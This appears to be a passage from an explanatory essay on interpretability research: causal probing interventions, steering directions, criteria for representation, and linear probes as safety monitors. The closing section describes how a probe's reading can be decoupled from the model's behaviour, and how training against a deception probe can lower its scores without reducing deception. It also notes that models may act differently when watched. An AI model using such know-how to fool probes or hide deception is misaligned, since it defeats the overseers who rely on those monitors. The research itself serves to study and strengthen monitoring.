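Removing one concept from an activation can also remove part of another. In the earlier example, better service in a restaurant review adds (1, 0) to the activation and better food adds (0.6, 0.8). Removing the service direction reduces the food contribution to (0, 0.8). If later layers read food along (0.6, 0.8), the food signal they receive falls from 1 to 0.64. The model may then do worse on questions about food, even if it never used the service direction to answer them.

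Researchers check an intervention for completeness (how fully it changes the target information) and selectivity (how little it changes everything else). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a trade-off between the two in all the leading methods it tested. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a stronger intervention may remove more of a concept, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the output changed because of the concept or because other information was damaged.

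Interventions that switched a concept to its opposite value were more complete and reliable than those that tried to remove it. For example, a researcher could change an activation from singular to plural and check whether the model now prefers "are" to "is". Predicting this change is also more specific than predicting a general drop in performance, because random damage is unlikely to produce the right verb.

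Comparing an intervention with the same intervention on random directions is necessary, but this test is often too easy to pass. Random directions usually miss the few along which activations vary most, and removing those few can do damage whatever information they carry. Fadnavis and colleagues tried three other ways of choosing four directions, including taking the four with the most variation. Removing the directions chosen in these ways lowered scores by 5 to 18.5 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A study should therefore show that removing a concept's direction does more damage than removing unrelated directions with similar variation.

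Steering has a different weakness. A direction may change the output without being the one the model normally uses for the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering directions for 950 concepts in a version of Gemma 2 2B. The concept's own SAE latent was among the 20 that best described the direction in at most 0.4% of cases, with any of the four steering methods at any of the five layers tested. If a direction for French matched the model's own concept of French, one might expect a French latent to be among those 20. The directions with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly at right angles to the concepts' latents.

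Some of this failure may be due to the latents. Many of the concepts came from *AxBench*, whose supposedly matching latents were often poor detectors. Shukla's result shows that steering and SAEs disagree, but it doesn't show which is closer to what the model does. Still, a successful steering experiment can't settle the question alone. A steered model might write in French because the direction represents French, or because the direction makes a French opening word more likely and the model then continues in French.

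Even a direction that corrects a model's mistakes may not represent the truth. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a search for directions that track whether a sum is correct. In three models, changing activations along the directions it found could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. But on new examples, a probe on those directions could predict the model's verdict perfectly and the correct verdict only at chance. The directions apparently represented the verdict the model was about to give. If a model wrongly judges a correct sum to be incorrect, pushing it towards "correct" fixes the mistake without using any information about arithmetic.

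### What else does representation require?

Philosophers have long argued that a state needs more than a correlation with something in order to represent it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into three criteria for a model's activations:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
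- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is evidence that a model's activations contain information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, Harding proposes making the property harder to read from the activation while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model uses the information, its performance should get worse.

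Harding measures how hard the property is to read by the entropy of a probe's predictions. For example, a probe that gives a 95% probability that a word is a noun has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the intervention reduces the probability to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The intervention has to raise the entropy for every accurate probe that could plausibly read the property as later layers do, because nobody knows which of these probes resembles the model's own method. Removing one probe's direction doesn't meet this standard if another simple probe still works. Harding doesn't specify exactly which probes count as plausible.

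The third criterion matters because researchers often want to explain mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, a probe should classify "waltzes" as a verb, and changing the activation to represent a noun should correct BERT's error. A change that corrected the error without changing the represented part of speech would not support the researcher's explanation.

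Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes and interventions are still not enough to support claims about beliefs, desires or intentions. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what the lawyer says, and both have to be fairly consistent, but they respond differently to circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change.

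A probe for truth could work equally well on either state. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour in many contexts, varying the prompts, the conversation so far, the tools available to the model and its training or standing instructions. They compare this to studying flight, where nobody could work out from a single ostrich feather that birds fly, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask how feathers help.

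This is a good argument against inferring beliefs from a single dataset, but it doesn't show that probes are too coarse in principle. A researcher could vary the evidence and the stakes separately and check how a probe's score changes, although Friedman and Duede point out that designing such a dataset would be a research project in itself. Behaviour can mislead too, since, as they acknowledge, a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. This is one reason to look inside the model. The objection matters much less for a concept such as French, because we can say that a model distinguishes French from English without attributing a belief to it.

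### Does a monitor need to read what the model uses?

Someone who wants a probe only as a monitor may not need to know whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. A probe that reliably flags dangerous requests is useful either way, just as a barometer is useful for predicting storms without causing them.

A monitor should sometimes detect something that doesn't affect the model's next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may recognise the toxic content and then safely predict that the platform "removed" it. In Gemma 2 2B, they identified internal features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the model's next token. Removing these features lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing the features that contributed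 only to the token changed it every time but barely changed the score. Someone who tested only whether what the probe reads affects the next token would have rejected the probe, although it may detect what a moderator needs to find.

The reply works as long as the relationship between the score and the behaviour stays the same. Fadnavis and colleagues changed that relationship in Gemma 2 2B by altering activations along both sets of directions. They shifted the part of the activations that they think drives the model's answer by the equivalent of 71 days, while keeping the probe's estimate of the date within 6 days of the original. They needed full access to the model and knowledge of both sets of directions, so this doesn't show that a model would learn to evade a probe by itself.

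Penalising a model for high scores on a deception probe can lower the scores without reducing deception if the model doesn't need the probe's direction in order to deceive. If it does, lowering the scores should also make deception harder. Evidence that the model uses the direction is therefore most valuable when developers will train against the probe. But further training can change which directions the model uses, so developers would still have to retest the probe on known cases of deception after each round.
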